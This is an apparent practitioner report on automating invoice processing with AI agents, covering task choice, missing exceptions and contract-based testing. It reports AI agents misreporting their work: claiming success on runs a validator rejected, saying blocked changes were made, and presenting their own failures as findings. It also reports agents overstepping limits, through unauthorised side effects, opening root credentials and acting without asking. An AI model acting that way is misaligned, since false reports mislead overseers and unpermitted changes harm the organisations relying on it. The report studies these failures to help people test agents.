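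The freelancers' own use of AI is relevant to how much of a task to hand over. Those who gave AI single steps worked 24.3% faster than people without it, while those who relied on it for the entire task worked 17.7% slower, partly because they had to check and debug the results. Only about a quarter of the freelancers used AI, and three-quarters of those used it for single steps, so the slowdown was measured in about three people. Wang and colleagues point out that these people may also have been less skilled to begin with.

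### What newer agents can do

The OpenHands agents ran on GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, which are far behind the models of late 2026, so these success rates are out of date. In January 2026, Vidgen, Mann and colleagues (2026) tested eight agents on tasks from investment banking, consulting and law in *APEX-Agents*, and the best scored 24.0%. By September, the top score on the leaderboard in Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* was 75.5%. Mercor had revised the benchmark in between, so the two scores are not strictly comparable, but agents have clearly improved a lot. They have also become better at operating a computer. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, and took roughly 40 minutes per task, while its predecessor scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes.

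Agents still often fail at difficult accounting work. *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 160 bookkeeping tasks set in ten invented companies. The best model, Claude Fable 5, met 56.4% of the grading criteria overall and 58.6% on tasks that involved posting transactions, bills and invoices. Each model attempted every task eight times. No model got more than 21.5% of the tasks completely right at least once, or more than 2.6% completely right all eight times. One successful demonstration is therefore weak evidence that an agent will succeed again.

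The error rate for the 720 ordinary invoices should be far lower than these figures suggest. Benchek and colleagues deliberately chose tasks on which three earlier models had done badly, and reconciling a company's accounts is much harder than paying an invoice that matches its order. They also left out tasks that require asking a person, so an agent could not earn credit by referring a doubtful case to someone.

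The kinds of mistake the models made are more relevant. Among 74 failures of the three best models, the researchers found none that involved tool use. Usually the model had the right documents but drew the wrong conclusion from them. In one case, Claude Fable 5 treated a programme director's report as a donor's written authorisation and released a restricted balance of $15,000. An invoice agent could similarly treat a buyer's email commenting on a price as acceptance of it.

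Paying more added little accuracy. With a budget of $50 per task, Claude Fable 5 cost an average of $32.36 and Muse Spark 1.1 cost $5.25, but their scores were less than four points apart. A department should therefore compare a few models on its own invoices before paying for the most expensive one.

The research group Epoch AI tests models on its own staff's work. Its October test covered six models and 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two leading models met 65% of the requirements on average, and that Epoch would have rejected or revised the work on every task if a person had submitted it. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length too low, and 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then presented these failures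 as a key finding about the models it was testing.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six newer models in November and found that none of them met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees, so newer models still fell short. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's general index of AI capabilities, so a general ranking is a poor way to choose a model for a particular job.

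Hong and colleagues found that models did better on Epoch's clearly defined tasks, such as data analysis, than on those that required judgement. This supports choosing tasks where success is clear, although Epoch's research and design work has little in common with paying invoices. Epoch removed a basic charting task from the test because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart at the first attempt, and it now partly automates that step in its daily work.

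### Asking workers what they want automated

Recordings show how people spend their time but not which tasks they would gladly give up. Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025), in *Future of Work with AI Agents*, asked 1,500 American workers about 844 computer tasks between January and May 2025. Participants first considered whether they enjoyed a task and feared for their jobs, then rated from 1 to 5 how much they wanted AI to do it for them completely. The average rating was above 3 for 46.1% of the tasks. The most common reason for wanting automation, given in 69% of the responses that rated it 3 or higher, was to free up time for more valuable work.

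The researchers also had AI experts rate how well agents could do the same tasks. The two sets of ratings had a correlation of only 0.17, where 1 would be perfect agreement, so workers do not necessarily want to hand over the tasks that agents can do. For 47.5% of the tasks, workers wanted more human involvement than the experts considered necessary. The experts' ratings date from early 2025 and probably understate what agents can do now, so the gap may have grown.

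Shao and colleagues compared the survey with records of how people were using Anthropic's Claude chatbot. The ten occupations in which workers most wanted automation accounted for 1.26% of that use. The researchers concluded that usage records can lag behind what workers need. That is plausible, but the share may also be low because the ten occupations employ few people.

Shao and colleagues acknowledge that workers may hold back in surveys too, and a clerk questioned by their own manager has more reason to do so than an anonymous study participant. Workers' wishes also don't show whether a task is safe to hand over. The invented clerks, for example, might be glad to stop phoning suppliers about new bank details. The manager could instead ask what would worry them if a new colleague took over the task. They can answer that without taking a position on automation, and their answers may reveal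 serious mistakes that no recording contains.

### Automating all, part or none of a task

Automating a whole task saves the most time because nobody has to pass work back and forth. It suits tasks with a clear result and a capped loss, such as the 720 ordinary invoices with a payment limit. But if comparing the order, the delivery and the invoice requires no judgement, a script could do it instead, and probably faster, as in the test with medical reports. An agent is worth its extra cost when invoices arrive in hundreds of layouts or through websites that keep changing. Even then, a script can check which invoices qualify and pass only those to the agent.

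The 150 price differences are better suited to partial automation. An agent could collect the documents, calculate the difference and draft a question to the buyer, and a clerk would decide whether the reply amounts to acceptance. If this cut her time on each from 14 minutes to six, the department would save 20 hours a month. Wang and colleagues divided a data analysis task this way after the agent Manus had failed it because it got stuck looking for files. Once a person had gathered the files, the agent produced a correct result 68.7% faster than the person working alone. They recommend giving agents the steps that a program can carry out reliably, such as cleaning a spreadsheet, and leaving people the steps that depend on reading images. However, a clerk who sees only the agent's summary may not notice what it left out.

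Sometimes the department should change the process before automating it. Suppose most of the 80 invoices without a purchase order come from phone orders. An agent could chase the missing purchase orders every month, but then people would have little reason to fix the cause. If the department returned invoices without an order number and the 80 fell to 20, it would save 12 hours a month without an agent. This change requires the cooperation of buyers and suppliers and may take months. It also makes the existing recordings obsolete, so the department would have to record the new process before automating what remains. Before removing any step, the department should find out whether it serves as a check.

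The six changes of bank details should stay with the clerks. They take 1.5 hours a month, so an agent could save at most €60 a month, and one €30,000 fraud would cancel more than 40 years of those savings. The 14 variants that occur once a month are also poor candidates, since writing and testing a procedure for each would take longer than doing the work. If clerks keep these tasks, the department must retain enough people who know how to handle them, and clerks who rarely see ordinary invoices may become worse at spotting unusual ones. The department could reconsider the decision every six months, but a better model would not increase the maximum saving on changes of bank details.

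## Finding the exceptions that the record leaves out

The invented department can keep changes of bank details away from its agent because somebody there knows they are dangerous, but it can't do the same for an exception nobody has noticed. Some exceptions are missing from the record only because they are rare, and a longer recording will eventually capture them. Others would still be missing after a year of recording every clerk, so the department has to look for them in other ways, mainly by questioning the people who do the work.

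### Why exceptions go missing

| Why the exception is missing | Example in the invented department | Effect of more recording |
|---|---|---|
| The case never arose | No supplier changed its bank details that week | The case becomes more likely to turn up |
| The analyst filtered it out | A filter keeps only the most common 95% of cases | None, if the filter works by percentage |
| The check left no trace | The clerk phones the supplier, or knows from memory what it usually charges | None |
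| The clerk considered an alternative and rejected it | She wonders whether an invoice is a duplicate, decides it isn't and pays | Small: she may hold other invoices, but the reason stays invisible |
| The clerk hid a workaround | She closes her private spreadsheet before the recording starts | None, and she may hide it for longer |

If a filter removes exceptions that fall below a set percentage of cases, recording for longer does not bring them back, because their share stays the same. Six changes of bank details in 1,000 invoices a month become 72 in 12,000 over a year, which is still 0.6%. A filter with a fixed minimum of ten cases would keep them after two months, so an analyst should check which kind the software uses.

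An option that a worker considered and rejected is hard to find because the result looks ordinary. Suppose a clerk sees two invoices for the same amount, remembers that this supplier bills weekly, and pays both. The screen shows two normal payments and no sign that she considered holding one.

An exception can be missing from the record for several reasons at once. The change of bank details is rare, a filter removes it, and the phone call leaves no trace. A department that records for longer and switches off the filter will find the edit to the supplier's record but not the phone call, and may then believe it has found the whole exception.

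### How much a sample can rule out

If the five clerks record their work for a week, the recordings will cover 250 invoices. The chance that none of them involves a change of bank details is 0.994²⁵⁰, or 22%. If a clerk instead demonstrates one invoice chosen at random, the chance that it doesn't involve such a change is 99.4%.

An analyst who has seen no case of an exception in 250 invoices usually wants to know how common it could still be. The standard upper limit is the rate at which a sample of that size would contain no cases 5% of the time. If *p* is that rate, solving (1 − *p*)²⁵⁰ = 0.05 gives about 1.2%. Statisticians approximate the limit as 3/*n*, where *n* is the sample size, and call this the rule of three. Up to about twelve invoices a month could therefore need special treatment that never appeared in the week's recordings. To lower the limit to 0.1%, the department would need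 to examine about 3,000 invoices without finding a case.

The rule covers one kind of exception at a time. If the department had 20 kinds that each occurred in 0.6% of invoices, a week of recording would miss four or five of those kinds on average.

The rule also requires someone to name the exception first, whereas the Good-Turing estimate gives the share of future cases that will belong to kinds nobody has seen yet. *Estimating the size of a set using cascading exclusion* (2025) explains it with a zoologist who records animals on an island. The chance that the next animal belongs to a new species is roughly the number of species seen exactly once, divided by the number of animals seen. The department's log of 1,000 invoices illustrates why. An invoice that is the only one to follow its variant would have been new to someone who had seen only the other 999. This is true of 14 invoices, so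 an invoice picked at random from the log has a 1.4% chance of being one of them, and about 1.4% of future invoices should follow variants that are not in the log.

A related formula, Chao1, estimates how many kinds are still unseen. It squares the number of kinds seen once and divides the result by twice the number of kinds seen twice. *Determining Window Sizes using Species Estimation for Accurate Process Mining over Streams* (2025) applies the formula to event logs. If four of the department's variants occurred twice, the formula gives 14² ÷ 8, or about 25 unseen variants beyond the 26 in the log. The log would then cover 98.6% of the invoices but only about half of the variants. With the same four variants, a standard approximation gives a range of 0.5% to 2.3% for the share of invoices not covered, which was estimated at 1.4%.

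These formulas can mislead in small samples. If a clerk records five ordinary invoices, no variant occurs exactly once, and the Good-Turing estimate is zero. Logging errors can raise the estimate, because each one can create a variant that occurs only once. Some of the department's 14 such variants may be logging errors.

These calculations assume that each invoice is an independent draw and that the probabilities stay fixed. Seasonal work violates both assumptions. Suppose the 72 changes of bank details in a year all arrive in January. The average rate is still 0.6%, but they would make up 7.2% of January's invoices, and a recording of 250 invoices in June would miss them all. The department should therefore draw its sample from a full year of the event log, including the year-end closing, and ask the clerks which jobs happen only once a year.

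The estimates also count only differences that the log can show, so the 1.4% does not include hidden checks such as the phone call.

### The change of bank details, as recorded

Suppose the department is lucky and records one of the six cases. The recording of this invented invoice might look like this:

| Time | What the recording shows | What the clerk did |
|---|---|---|
| 14:02 | Opens invoice 6120 | Noticed an unfamiliar account number |
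| 14:04 | Opens the supplier's record | Looked up the phone number on file |
| 14:05 to 14:14 | No activity | Phoned the supplier, who confirmed the change |
| 14:14 | Edits the account number | Entered the new account |
| 14:17 | Releases the payment | Paid the invoice |

A language model that turns this recording into a procedure will probably write four steps: open the invoice, open the supplier's record, enter the new account number, and release the payment. Each step is accurate, and a reviewer who compares them with the recording will find nothing wrong, but they leave out the fraud check. Criminals commonly pose as a supplier and announce a new bank account, and an agent that follows this procedure would pay them.

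The log also makes the procedure look safer than it is. If one request in 200 is fraudulent, there is a 70% chance that a year's 72 requests include no fraud. If a fraudulent one arrives, the clerk's call stops it, and the log shows an invoice that she put on hold and never paid. So every edit followed by a payment involves a genuine account. That record depends on the phone call, so it doesn't show how the procedure would perform without it. The agent would also leave out the call every time, whereas a clerk might forget it once.

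The recording does contain one clue, the nine minutes without activity. These invoices take 15 minutes each, while ordinary ones take six, and editing an account number does not explain the difference. An analyst who looks for unexplained time can ask the clerk about it or check whether the phone system logged an outgoing call at 14:05.

### Workarounds and unwritten knowledge

Researchers have studied workarounds most closely in hospitals. *Factors associated with workarounds in barcode‐assisted medication administration in hospitals* (van der Veen, Taxis and colleagues, 2020) describes four Dutch hospitals where nurses had to scan barcodes on the patient's wristband and on the medicine so that software could compare both with the prescription. Between 2014 and 2016, trained observers watched 272 nurses give medicine 5,793 times. In 62.7% of these cases, the nurse departed from the scanning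 procedure at least once. The most common type of workaround was procedural, such as not scanning at all. Some patients had no barcode on their wristband, and some nurses scanned medicine for several patients at once or ignored alerts.

The nurses knew that someone was watching them, though not exactly what the observer was recording, so workarounds may be even more common when nobody is watching. The odds of a workaround were 5.6 times as high on wards with six or more patients per nurse as on wards with five or fewer. An earlier analysis of the same hospitals found that workarounds were associated with medication errors, though an observational study can't show that they caused the errors.

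An analyst working from the scanner's log would notice the missing scans but could miss other workarounds. *Association Between Workarounds and Medication Administration Errors in Bar Code-Assisted Medication Administration* summarises earlier research by Koppel and colleagues, who found 15 types of workaround with 31 causes. In one type, staff fixed patients' barcodes to the computer cart, so a nurse could scan the code without going to the bedside. The log would then show a correct identity check that never took place, and conformance checking would pass it.

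Office workers also know a lot that their employers have not written down. For *Labor as Capital* (2025), Cullen, Li and Li surveyed 1,039 American workers online. More than 80% said they had at least some expertise in dealing with clients and managing projects that went beyond their firm's documents and training materials. Everyone watched a video about what AI can do at work, and half saw a version that also mentioned that employers can train such systems on monitoring data. Those who saw this version were more likely to say that they would refuse extra monitoring or withhold documentation. If they had useful information in private messages or their own AI prompts, they were also about 6% less willing to share it. The draft is marked preliminary and records what people say they would do, but the direction of the effect is plausible.

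In *When My Skill Becomes Agent Skill*, Song, Zhu and colleagues (2026) asked 61 professionals in human resources, marketing, sales and management to make an actual decision about sharing their knowledge. The participants first did a simulated task that called for judgement, such as handling a customer's request for a discount above the seller's approval limit. Software then extracted reusable knowledge from their answers, written reasoning and chats with simulated coworkers. Of the 31 people asked to share this knowledge with human professionals, 30 agreed, compared with 23 of the 30 asked to share it with AI systems.

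The largest gap was for written reasoning, which 67% released to AI and 87% to people, although the study was small enough that this difference could be chance. Screen recordings don't capture reasoning, so it matters if people withhold it. The participants also didn't risk losing a job with the organisation asking. The invented clerks do, and some may agree to share their knowledge but leave out the parts that make them hard to replace. Giving employees credit might help. A registered trial called *Creating AI Coworkers* is designed to test whether recognition and career advancement persuade them to share more.

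### Copying what should not have happened

A procedure can also be wrong because it faithfully copies a mistake in the record, even a common one. Suppose the clerks in the invented example post freight charges to the wrong account on 200 invoices a month, and one careful colleague posts them correctly on ten. The mistake would pass every frequency filter, and the correct treatment would look like a rare variant.

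Shortcuts get into procedures in a similar way. At the end of the month, clerks might release payments without opening the delivery note. If they open it in only 60% of the recordings, the procedure will probably list opening it as optional. The clerks may know which suppliers they can trust without looking, but the agent doesn't have that information.

Copied decisions can also be illegal. In the 1980s, St George's Hospital Medical School in London screened applicants with a program written to reproduce its selectors' decisions, and the program agreed with them in 90 to 95% of cases. In 1988 Britain's Commission for Racial Equality found that the program gave lower scores to women and to people with non-European names. The program matched the selectors partly because it reproduced their prejudice, although the high agreement had looked like evidence of quality.

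An invoice department might ask suppliers with foreign names for extra proof of identity, or pay them later. This may be unlawful, depending on the country and the circumstances. Deleting the names from the recordings might not help, because an agent could learn the same pattern from addresses or bank codes. The department could compare delays and extra checks across groups of suppliers before it adopts the procedure. Someone responsible for the work then has to decide which observed steps to keep.

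Recordings can also produce rules that nobody followed. In Verses Over Variables' *How to create skills using screen recordings*, Lauren Eve Cantor describes recording herself as she published one event with three ticket prices. The resulting document presented those prices as policy. It also included advice to skip paid tickets for free events, which may be right, but the recording included no free event and nobody had decided on that rule.

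### How to find what is missing

The most direct method is to replay a recording with the clerk who made it, pause at each decision and ask why. Useful questions include what she looked at before clicking, what would have made her act differently, and what a new colleague would get wrong. *From Junior to Senior* (2026) used applied cognitive task analysis, a structured form of this method, with senior software engineers. For each step of a task, the engineers named the difficult judgements and the risks and benefits of leaving the step to AI. The researchers used the answers to design a study of programmers, but the same questions would also work in an invoice department.

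Even after structured questioning, the surgeons in the study of emergency airway procedures left out a third of the steps. If three clerks each forgot a third of the steps independently, only about 4% would be missing from their combined answers. In practice more will be missing, because experienced people tend to leave out the same steps, the ones they do automatically. It therefore helps to include someone who learned the job recently.

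People often find it easier to recall an event than to list exceptions. The psychologist John Flanagan described the critical incident technique in 1954, after wartime research on aircrew. The interviewer asks about a particular occasion, such as the last time the clerk stopped a payment that looked normal, and then asks what she noticed first, whom she asked, and what would have happened if she had paid. This could bring up the phone call about new bank details, even if the clerk thinks it too obvious to mention. People remember dramatic events more easily, though, so the interviewer should also ask about near misses and dull corrections.

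Complaints and reversals provide evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's memory. In the invented department, the analyst could search for reversed payments, credit notes, suppliers' reminders and auditors' comments, and trace each back to the step that went wrong. However, people don't report every error. *Nurses' workarounds in acute healthcare settings*, a review of research, cites a study in which nurses avoided having to report errors by redefining them. Complaints also won't reveal a check that works, because the check prevents the errors people would complain about. For example, the department may have no record of a fraudulent payment because the clerks always phone to check.

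As with recordings, the analyst should deliberately choose rare cases for these interviews. She could discuss one case from each of the 23 rare variants for 15 minutes with the clerk who handled it, which would take less than six hours in total. She should also include a few ordinary-looking invoices with long pauses, unusually large amounts or dates near the year-end, because common variants can contain exceptions too.

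The clerks can also spend half an hour with the draft procedure, trying to invent an invoice for which following it exactly would cause harm. This is easier than listing everything they know, and it gives them a reason to show their expertise. Two clerks who handle different suppliers will probably find different faults. The invoices they invent can later become test cases. Cantor similarly advises testing a skill on a case that is not in the recording. She also recommends saying exceptions aloud while recording, especially those that do not come up. She found that the strongest parts of her document came from the narration.

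An AI interviewer could do some of the questioning. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Tacit Knowledge Discovery in Organizational Contexts* (2025) describes an agent that talks to one employee after another to reconstruct the description of a database table. The agent recovered 94.9% of the information, often without reaching the person the information came from. But the companies and employees were simulated, and the information already existed in words. A real clerk may never have put into words why she phones a supplier, or may not want to tell an AI.

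The department can compare the results of two methods to estimate how many exceptions it has missed. Suppose interviews turn up 12 exceptions and the search of complaints turns up 10, with 6 on both lists. The department then knows of 16. The interviews found 6 of the 10 exceptions from the complaints, so they seem to find about 60% of all exceptions. Twelve is 60% of 20, which suggests that four are still missing. Ecologists estimate animal populations in the same way. The estimate assumes that the two methods are independent, and it will be too low if both tend to find the same obvious exceptions.

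### Whether a capable model would notice anyway

All this work would be unnecessary if a good model recognised exceptions unaided, and it may recognise some. Models are trained on many descriptions of invoice fraud, so even if its procedure doesn't mention the risk, a leading model of late 2026 might well stop when an invoice gives a new bank account, and could do better than a clerk in her first week.

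*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested what agents do with incomplete instructions. The researchers wrote seven versions of each of 48 computer tasks. One version was complete. In the other six, the goal, the context (such as which file to use) or the constraints (what the agent may not do) were either ambiguous or missing. Five models attempted every version three times with each of four harnesses, which are programs that connect a model to its tools, for a total of 20,160 runs. The researchers checked separately whether the agent finished the task and whether it obeyed the constraints of the complete version, including any it had not received.

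| Instructions | Finished the task | Obeyed the constraints | Did both | Asked a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | Not comparable |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 31.8% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 15.6% |
| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 5.8% |
| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 4.9% |

An agent without a goal often gets stuck or asks what to do, so somebody notices the gap. Without the constraints, the agents finished as many tasks as before, but every finished run broke a rule. For example, an agent without the rule about bank details can still complete the payment. Nakayama and colleagues' claim that an agent given an incomplete procedure "inevitably fails" is therefore untrue, and people can't rely on seeing a failure to learn that something is missing.

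A careful person might have guessed some of the rules, though it may seem unfair to blame an agent for breaking one that nobody gave it. In one task, an agent had to create a storage area. It succeeded in all three runs with complete instructions and all three without constraints, but it opened a file of root credentials, which give full control of a system, only in the runs without constraints. A fraudster benefits from a missing rule whether or not the agent could have known it. The researchers placed forbidden tools and files within reach, so an ordinary office would probably see fewer violations.

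The results also give little support to the idea that general ability makes up for missing rules. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna had the two highest success rates with complete instructions but the two lowest across the six incomplete versions. The test did not include newer models such as GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, which may do better. A department would have to check this on its own work.

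Developers can train agents to ask more often. In *CLEAT* (2026), an agent trained to do so asked a question on 85.6% of deliberately vague instructions, and it judged correctly in 84% of all cases whether a question was necessary. The harness also affects how often agents ask. In the tests by Huang and colleagues, agents asked questions in 26.6% of incomplete runs with one harness and in about 10% with the other three. A vague instruction shows that something is missing, but the procedure for changing bank details looks clear and complete, so it gives the agent no obvious reason to ask. Huang and colleagues estimate that even if someone had answered every question the agents asked, success without constraints would have risen only from zero to 3.2%.

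Which exceptions a model can notice depends on the knowledge they require. General knowledge may be enough to spot a suspicious bank account, but it doesn't include the invented department's own rules. Because of a dispute two years ago, the department holds one building contractor's invoices until the site manager has inspected the work. If nobody wrote this down, even a model that reasoned perfectly would pay on time. A model might also spot a problem but handle it badly, for example by emailing the address on a fraudulent invoice to ask whether the new account is genuine.

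An inferred procedure can also make the agent less cautious. A model that, left to its own judgment, would hesitate over a new account may go ahead if its instructions tell it to enter the number and pay. It can reasonably assume that the procedure is an official decision and that the department has already considered the risk, even though nobody made such a decision.

The department can limit the damage before it finds every exception. When Huang and colleagues stated the constraints, the agents obeyed them in 98.7% of runs. The researchers advise users to start by writing down what an agent may access, what it may do and which changes need approval. The rule "Never edit a supplier's record" protects the department against fraudulent account changes even if nobody remembers to mention the phone call. It also covers any other exception that involves such an edit, including those no clerk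 has met yet.

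## Testing the procedure before the agent is allowed to act

An agent can break the rule "Never edit a supplier's record" during a run that otherwise looks perfect. Before the agent handles real payments, the invented department should write down what its records should look like after a correct run and check test runs against that. Checking whether the agent followed the same steps as the clerk is easier but much less useful.

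### Resemblance to the recording

A simple test compares the agent's steps with the recorded ones and counts the matches. The test marks some correct runs as failures, because most tasks can be done in more than one way. *A Comprehensive Survey of Agents for Computer Use* (2025) cites an agent that succeeded in 12% of tasks when it had to match a recorded path and in 36% when its developers evaluated it online.

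An agent that matches the recorded actions more often can still be the worse agent. *GUI-Libra* (2026) gives an example with three possible actions: the recorded one, another valid one and an invalid one. One agent chooses them with probabilities of 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1, and another with probabilities of 0.4, 0.1 and 0.5. The second agent matches the recording twice as often, but it acts correctly only 50% of the time, compared with 90% for the first.

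The survey treats the matching score as a lower bound on real success, which is true only if the recorded work was done correctly. An agent that perfectly matched the recorded change of bank details would skip the phone call. Comparing the agent with a written procedure has the same weakness. In an example in *TRACE* (2026), an agent checks an invoice for $45,000. Its procedure requires a procurement review only from $50,000, but current policy requires one above $25,000. The agent ignores a field in the supplier's record that marks a review as necessary, because the procedure doesn't mention that field.

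An agent can also take the right steps in the right order and still do damage. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (Banerjee, Lan and Cao, 2026) describes a run in which a $15.50 checkout went through twice. The agent's reply, its actions and their order all passed their checks. Only a check of the database caught the mistake, by finding that the customer's loyalty balance was 310 instead of 155.

### A contract for paying an invoice

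A task contract describes the result, so it doesn't matter which buttons the agent pressed. This one covers the ordinary invoices in the invented department and uses the €2,000 limit suggested earlier.

| Part of the contract | Content |
|---|---|
| Starting state | The invoice is unpaid and not on hold. The order, delivery and invoice agree on items, quantities and price. The account number on the invoice matches the supplier's record. The amount is €2,000 or less. |
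| Required end state | There is exactly one payment for the invoice, in the right amount and currency, to the account on file. The invoice is marked as paid. |
| Permitted changes | One new payment and the status of this invoice. If the agent stops, one entry in the clerks' queue. |
| Forbidden changes | Everything else, including edits to suppliers, orders and other invoices, and messages to anyone outside the department. |
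| Conditions for stopping | Part of the starting state is missing, the system refuses an entry or gives an unclear reply, or a new message about the invoice arrives. The agent then makes no further changes and passes the invoice to a clerk with the reason. |

Someone in finance who did not derive the procedure should write the contract, using the exceptions the clerks reported, so that the contract does not share the procedure's gaps.

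The contract forbids "everything else" because a list of forbidden changes would contain only those that somebody had thought of. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) applies the same principle in testing 11 models on 201 email, calendar and ticket tasks. It specifies the goal and the permitted changes separately, and counts any other change as unauthorised. Agents reached the goal in 89.2% of runs, and 12.8% of those runs also contained an unauthorised change. The 12.8% figure overstates the problem for ordinary work because it includes 45 tasks with ambiguous requests, where the agent should have asked a question and the goal counted as met whatever the agent did. In the other 156 tasks, 4.1% of the runs that reached the goal contained an unauthorised change.

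The models differed much more in their side effects than in their success rates. GPT-5.4 reached the goal in 88.1% of runs and DeepSeek V3.2 in 87.6%, but GPT-5.4 made unauthorised changes in 7.5% of runs and DeepSeek V3.2 in 23.9%. Across all the models, agents made a change without asking in 38.8% of the ambiguous runs, although their instructions told them to ask. "Stop if anything is unclear" is therefore too weak a condition, whereas "Stop if the two account numbers differ" is better because a tester can check whether the agent obeyed it.

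The starting state belongs in the contract because the same click can be right for one invoice and wrong for another. *LatentRiskBench* (Cong, He et al., 2026) contains pairs of workflows that end in the same action but differ in what came before, such as whether someone had given a required approval. A checker that was given only the final action caught 9 of 100 violations, while one that also inferred the workflow's state from the earlier steps caught 96.

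The department should also make the software end the run when the agent puts an invoice in the clerks' queue. In the tests for *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026), some coding agents reported a problem to a person and then carried on working, so the researchers made the software end the run after an accepted report.

### LegacyWorld

*LegacyWorld* (Reintjes, Chand and colleagues, August 2026) applied such contracts to 28 workflows in Windows programs. The workflows covered dental practice software, clinical records, accounting and a few simple tasks such as saving a text file. Seventeen change something on the computer, and experts had confirmed that 18 represent real work.

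Each run started in a fresh virtual machine, which is a simulated computer that testers can reset. Software recorded the relevant files, database rows and windows before and after the run. A validator, a program written for that task, then compared the two records with the contract. For a change to a patient's record, for example, the validator accepted only the intended row or field. It did not rely on what the agent said it had done. Combining the validator's verdict with the agent's report gives four outcomes:

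| | Validator accepts the result | Validator rejects the result |
|---|---|---|
| Agent reports success | Valid success | Invalid success |
| Agent fails, stops or runs out of time | Valid failure | Invalid failure |

Atomicity is the share of runs in the middle column. Reintjes and colleagues call the remaining share the unsafe side-effect rate, although it also includes runs where the agent changed nothing but returned a wrong answer, such as another patient's record number.

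Six agents attempted every workflow with two sets of instructions. Experts wrote one set, and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the other from screen recordings of the same tasks.

| Agent | Valid success, expert instructions | Valid success, video instructions | Unsafe side effects, expert instructions | Unsafe side effects, video instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.6% | 50.0% | 10.7% | 10.7% |
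| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75.0% | 53.6% | 17.9% | 17.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 71.4% | 46.4% | 14.3% | 14.3% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 42.9% | 25.0% | 35.7% | 35.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Computer Use | 7.1% | 10.7% | 7.1% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.6% | 3.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The instructions from video mainly made agents less useful. With them, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 14 workflows instead of 22, and the other eight all became valid failures. This is reassuring about safety, but an agent that fails on half its tasks still leaves clerks with a lot of work.

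GPT-5.4 had perfect atomicity but completed only one of 28 workflows. An agent that did nothing would also have perfect atomicity, so the measure is of little use without the share of valid successes. The same model did well on the email, calendar and ticket tasks, where it used structured commands instead of a mouse and screenshots. So its failure here may come more from how it worked with the screen-control software than from its general ability.

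Agents usually reported success when something had gone wrong. The published percentages work out to 46 rejected runs out of 336, and the agent reported success in 38 of those 46. A department that investigated only reported failures would have missed all 38. Agents reported success 169 times in total, so more than one in five of those reports was wrong.

In one of these runs, an agent added a new patient to the dental software. It reported success and returned a record with plausible personal and insurance details. The validator found that the database contained the insurance number 4212505 instead of 1234567890. Someone reading the agent's report would have had little reason to check the database. The same mistake in a supplier's account number could misdirect every later payment.

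The study ran each agent only once on each workflow with each set of instructions. Three bad runs out of 28 are compatible with a true rate of bad runs between about 2% and 28%, so the identical rates in the two columns may be partly coincidence. GPT-5.4's 28 clean runs do not rule out a true rate of 10%. All six models are well behind the best models of late 2026, so their scores are a poor guide to how a current agent would perform.

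The test of video instructions was also easier than the invented department's situation. Each recording showed a single run with no mistakes or exceptions. The researchers supplied the contract, the inputs and an example of the expected answer, so the video only had to provide the steps. A department with only recordings must write the contract itself, and if the contract is wrong, the validators will approve bad runs. Validators also miss changes in any part of the system they do not monitor.

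### Results from newer models

Newer models complete more work but still report changes that they did not make. *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (Sadon, Gruenbaum and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models in October on 41 tasks in simulated companies, three times each. A gateway let the agents read everything but blocked and recorded every change they attempted. In most tasks, the gateway told the agents that the change had failed. Of the 2,304 runs that produced an answer, 40% contained a violation. Every task contained a trap, so this is not the rate to expect in ordinary work.

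False claims were the most common violation, occurring in 290 runs. Typically, the gateway refused a change and the agent then told a customer or colleague that the change had been made. All 19 models made false claims at least once. GPT-6 Astra and Nova Pro had violations in similar shares of their runs, 22% and 23%, but GPT-6 Astra did the task correctly in 72% of runs and Nova Pro in only 25%. Like GPT-5.4, Nova Pro avoided violations by getting little done.

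Partial-credit scores are unsuitable for deciding whether an agent may pay invoices, because an agent that paid the right amount on time, in the right currency, but to the wrong account would earn most of the credit. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) checks an average of 27 points in each of its 108 long computer tasks. Claude Opus 4.8 earned 54.8% of the available credit but completed only 20.6% of the tasks in full. Epoch AI explains that the public leaderboard lists both kinds of score. The 72.6% that OpenAI reports for GPT-6 Astra is probably a partial-credit score.

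### The order of testing

The invented department could run four tests, starting with those that cannot affect a real supplier. The thresholds are suggestions for its 720 ordinary invoices.

| Test | What it can show | What it cannot show | Result that stops the project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past invoices with known outcomes | How often the agent decides correctly on common work | What would have followed from a different decision | Three wrong payments in 300, or one forbidden change |
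| Deliberately rare cases | Whether the agent stops for the exceptions people know about | How common exceptions are, and any that nobody thought of | One forbidden payment or edit |
| A copy of the system | What the agent really changes, including when it fails halfway | Effects in parts that nobody copied or monitors | One forbidden change, or a change nobody can explain |
| Shadow running | How the agent handles live invoices, including new variants | What happens once its own actions take effect | One proposal to make a forbidden change, or too little time saved |

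After a stop, the team should find the cause, fix it and repeat the test. *AgentCheck* (2026) describes software that reruns an agent against the same fault after a fix, which shows whether the fix worked on that case. The team should also test new cases, because a fix can work only on the old ones. If the agent fails a second time for a reason nobody understands, the work should stay with the clerks.

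### Past invoices with known outcomes

In a historical replay, the agent receives old invoices and says what it would do with each. Testers have to restore the file to what it contained when the invoice arrived, because otherwise the agent could read the answer from the buyer's acceptance or the payment. The invoices should also come from a month whose records were not used to write the procedure.

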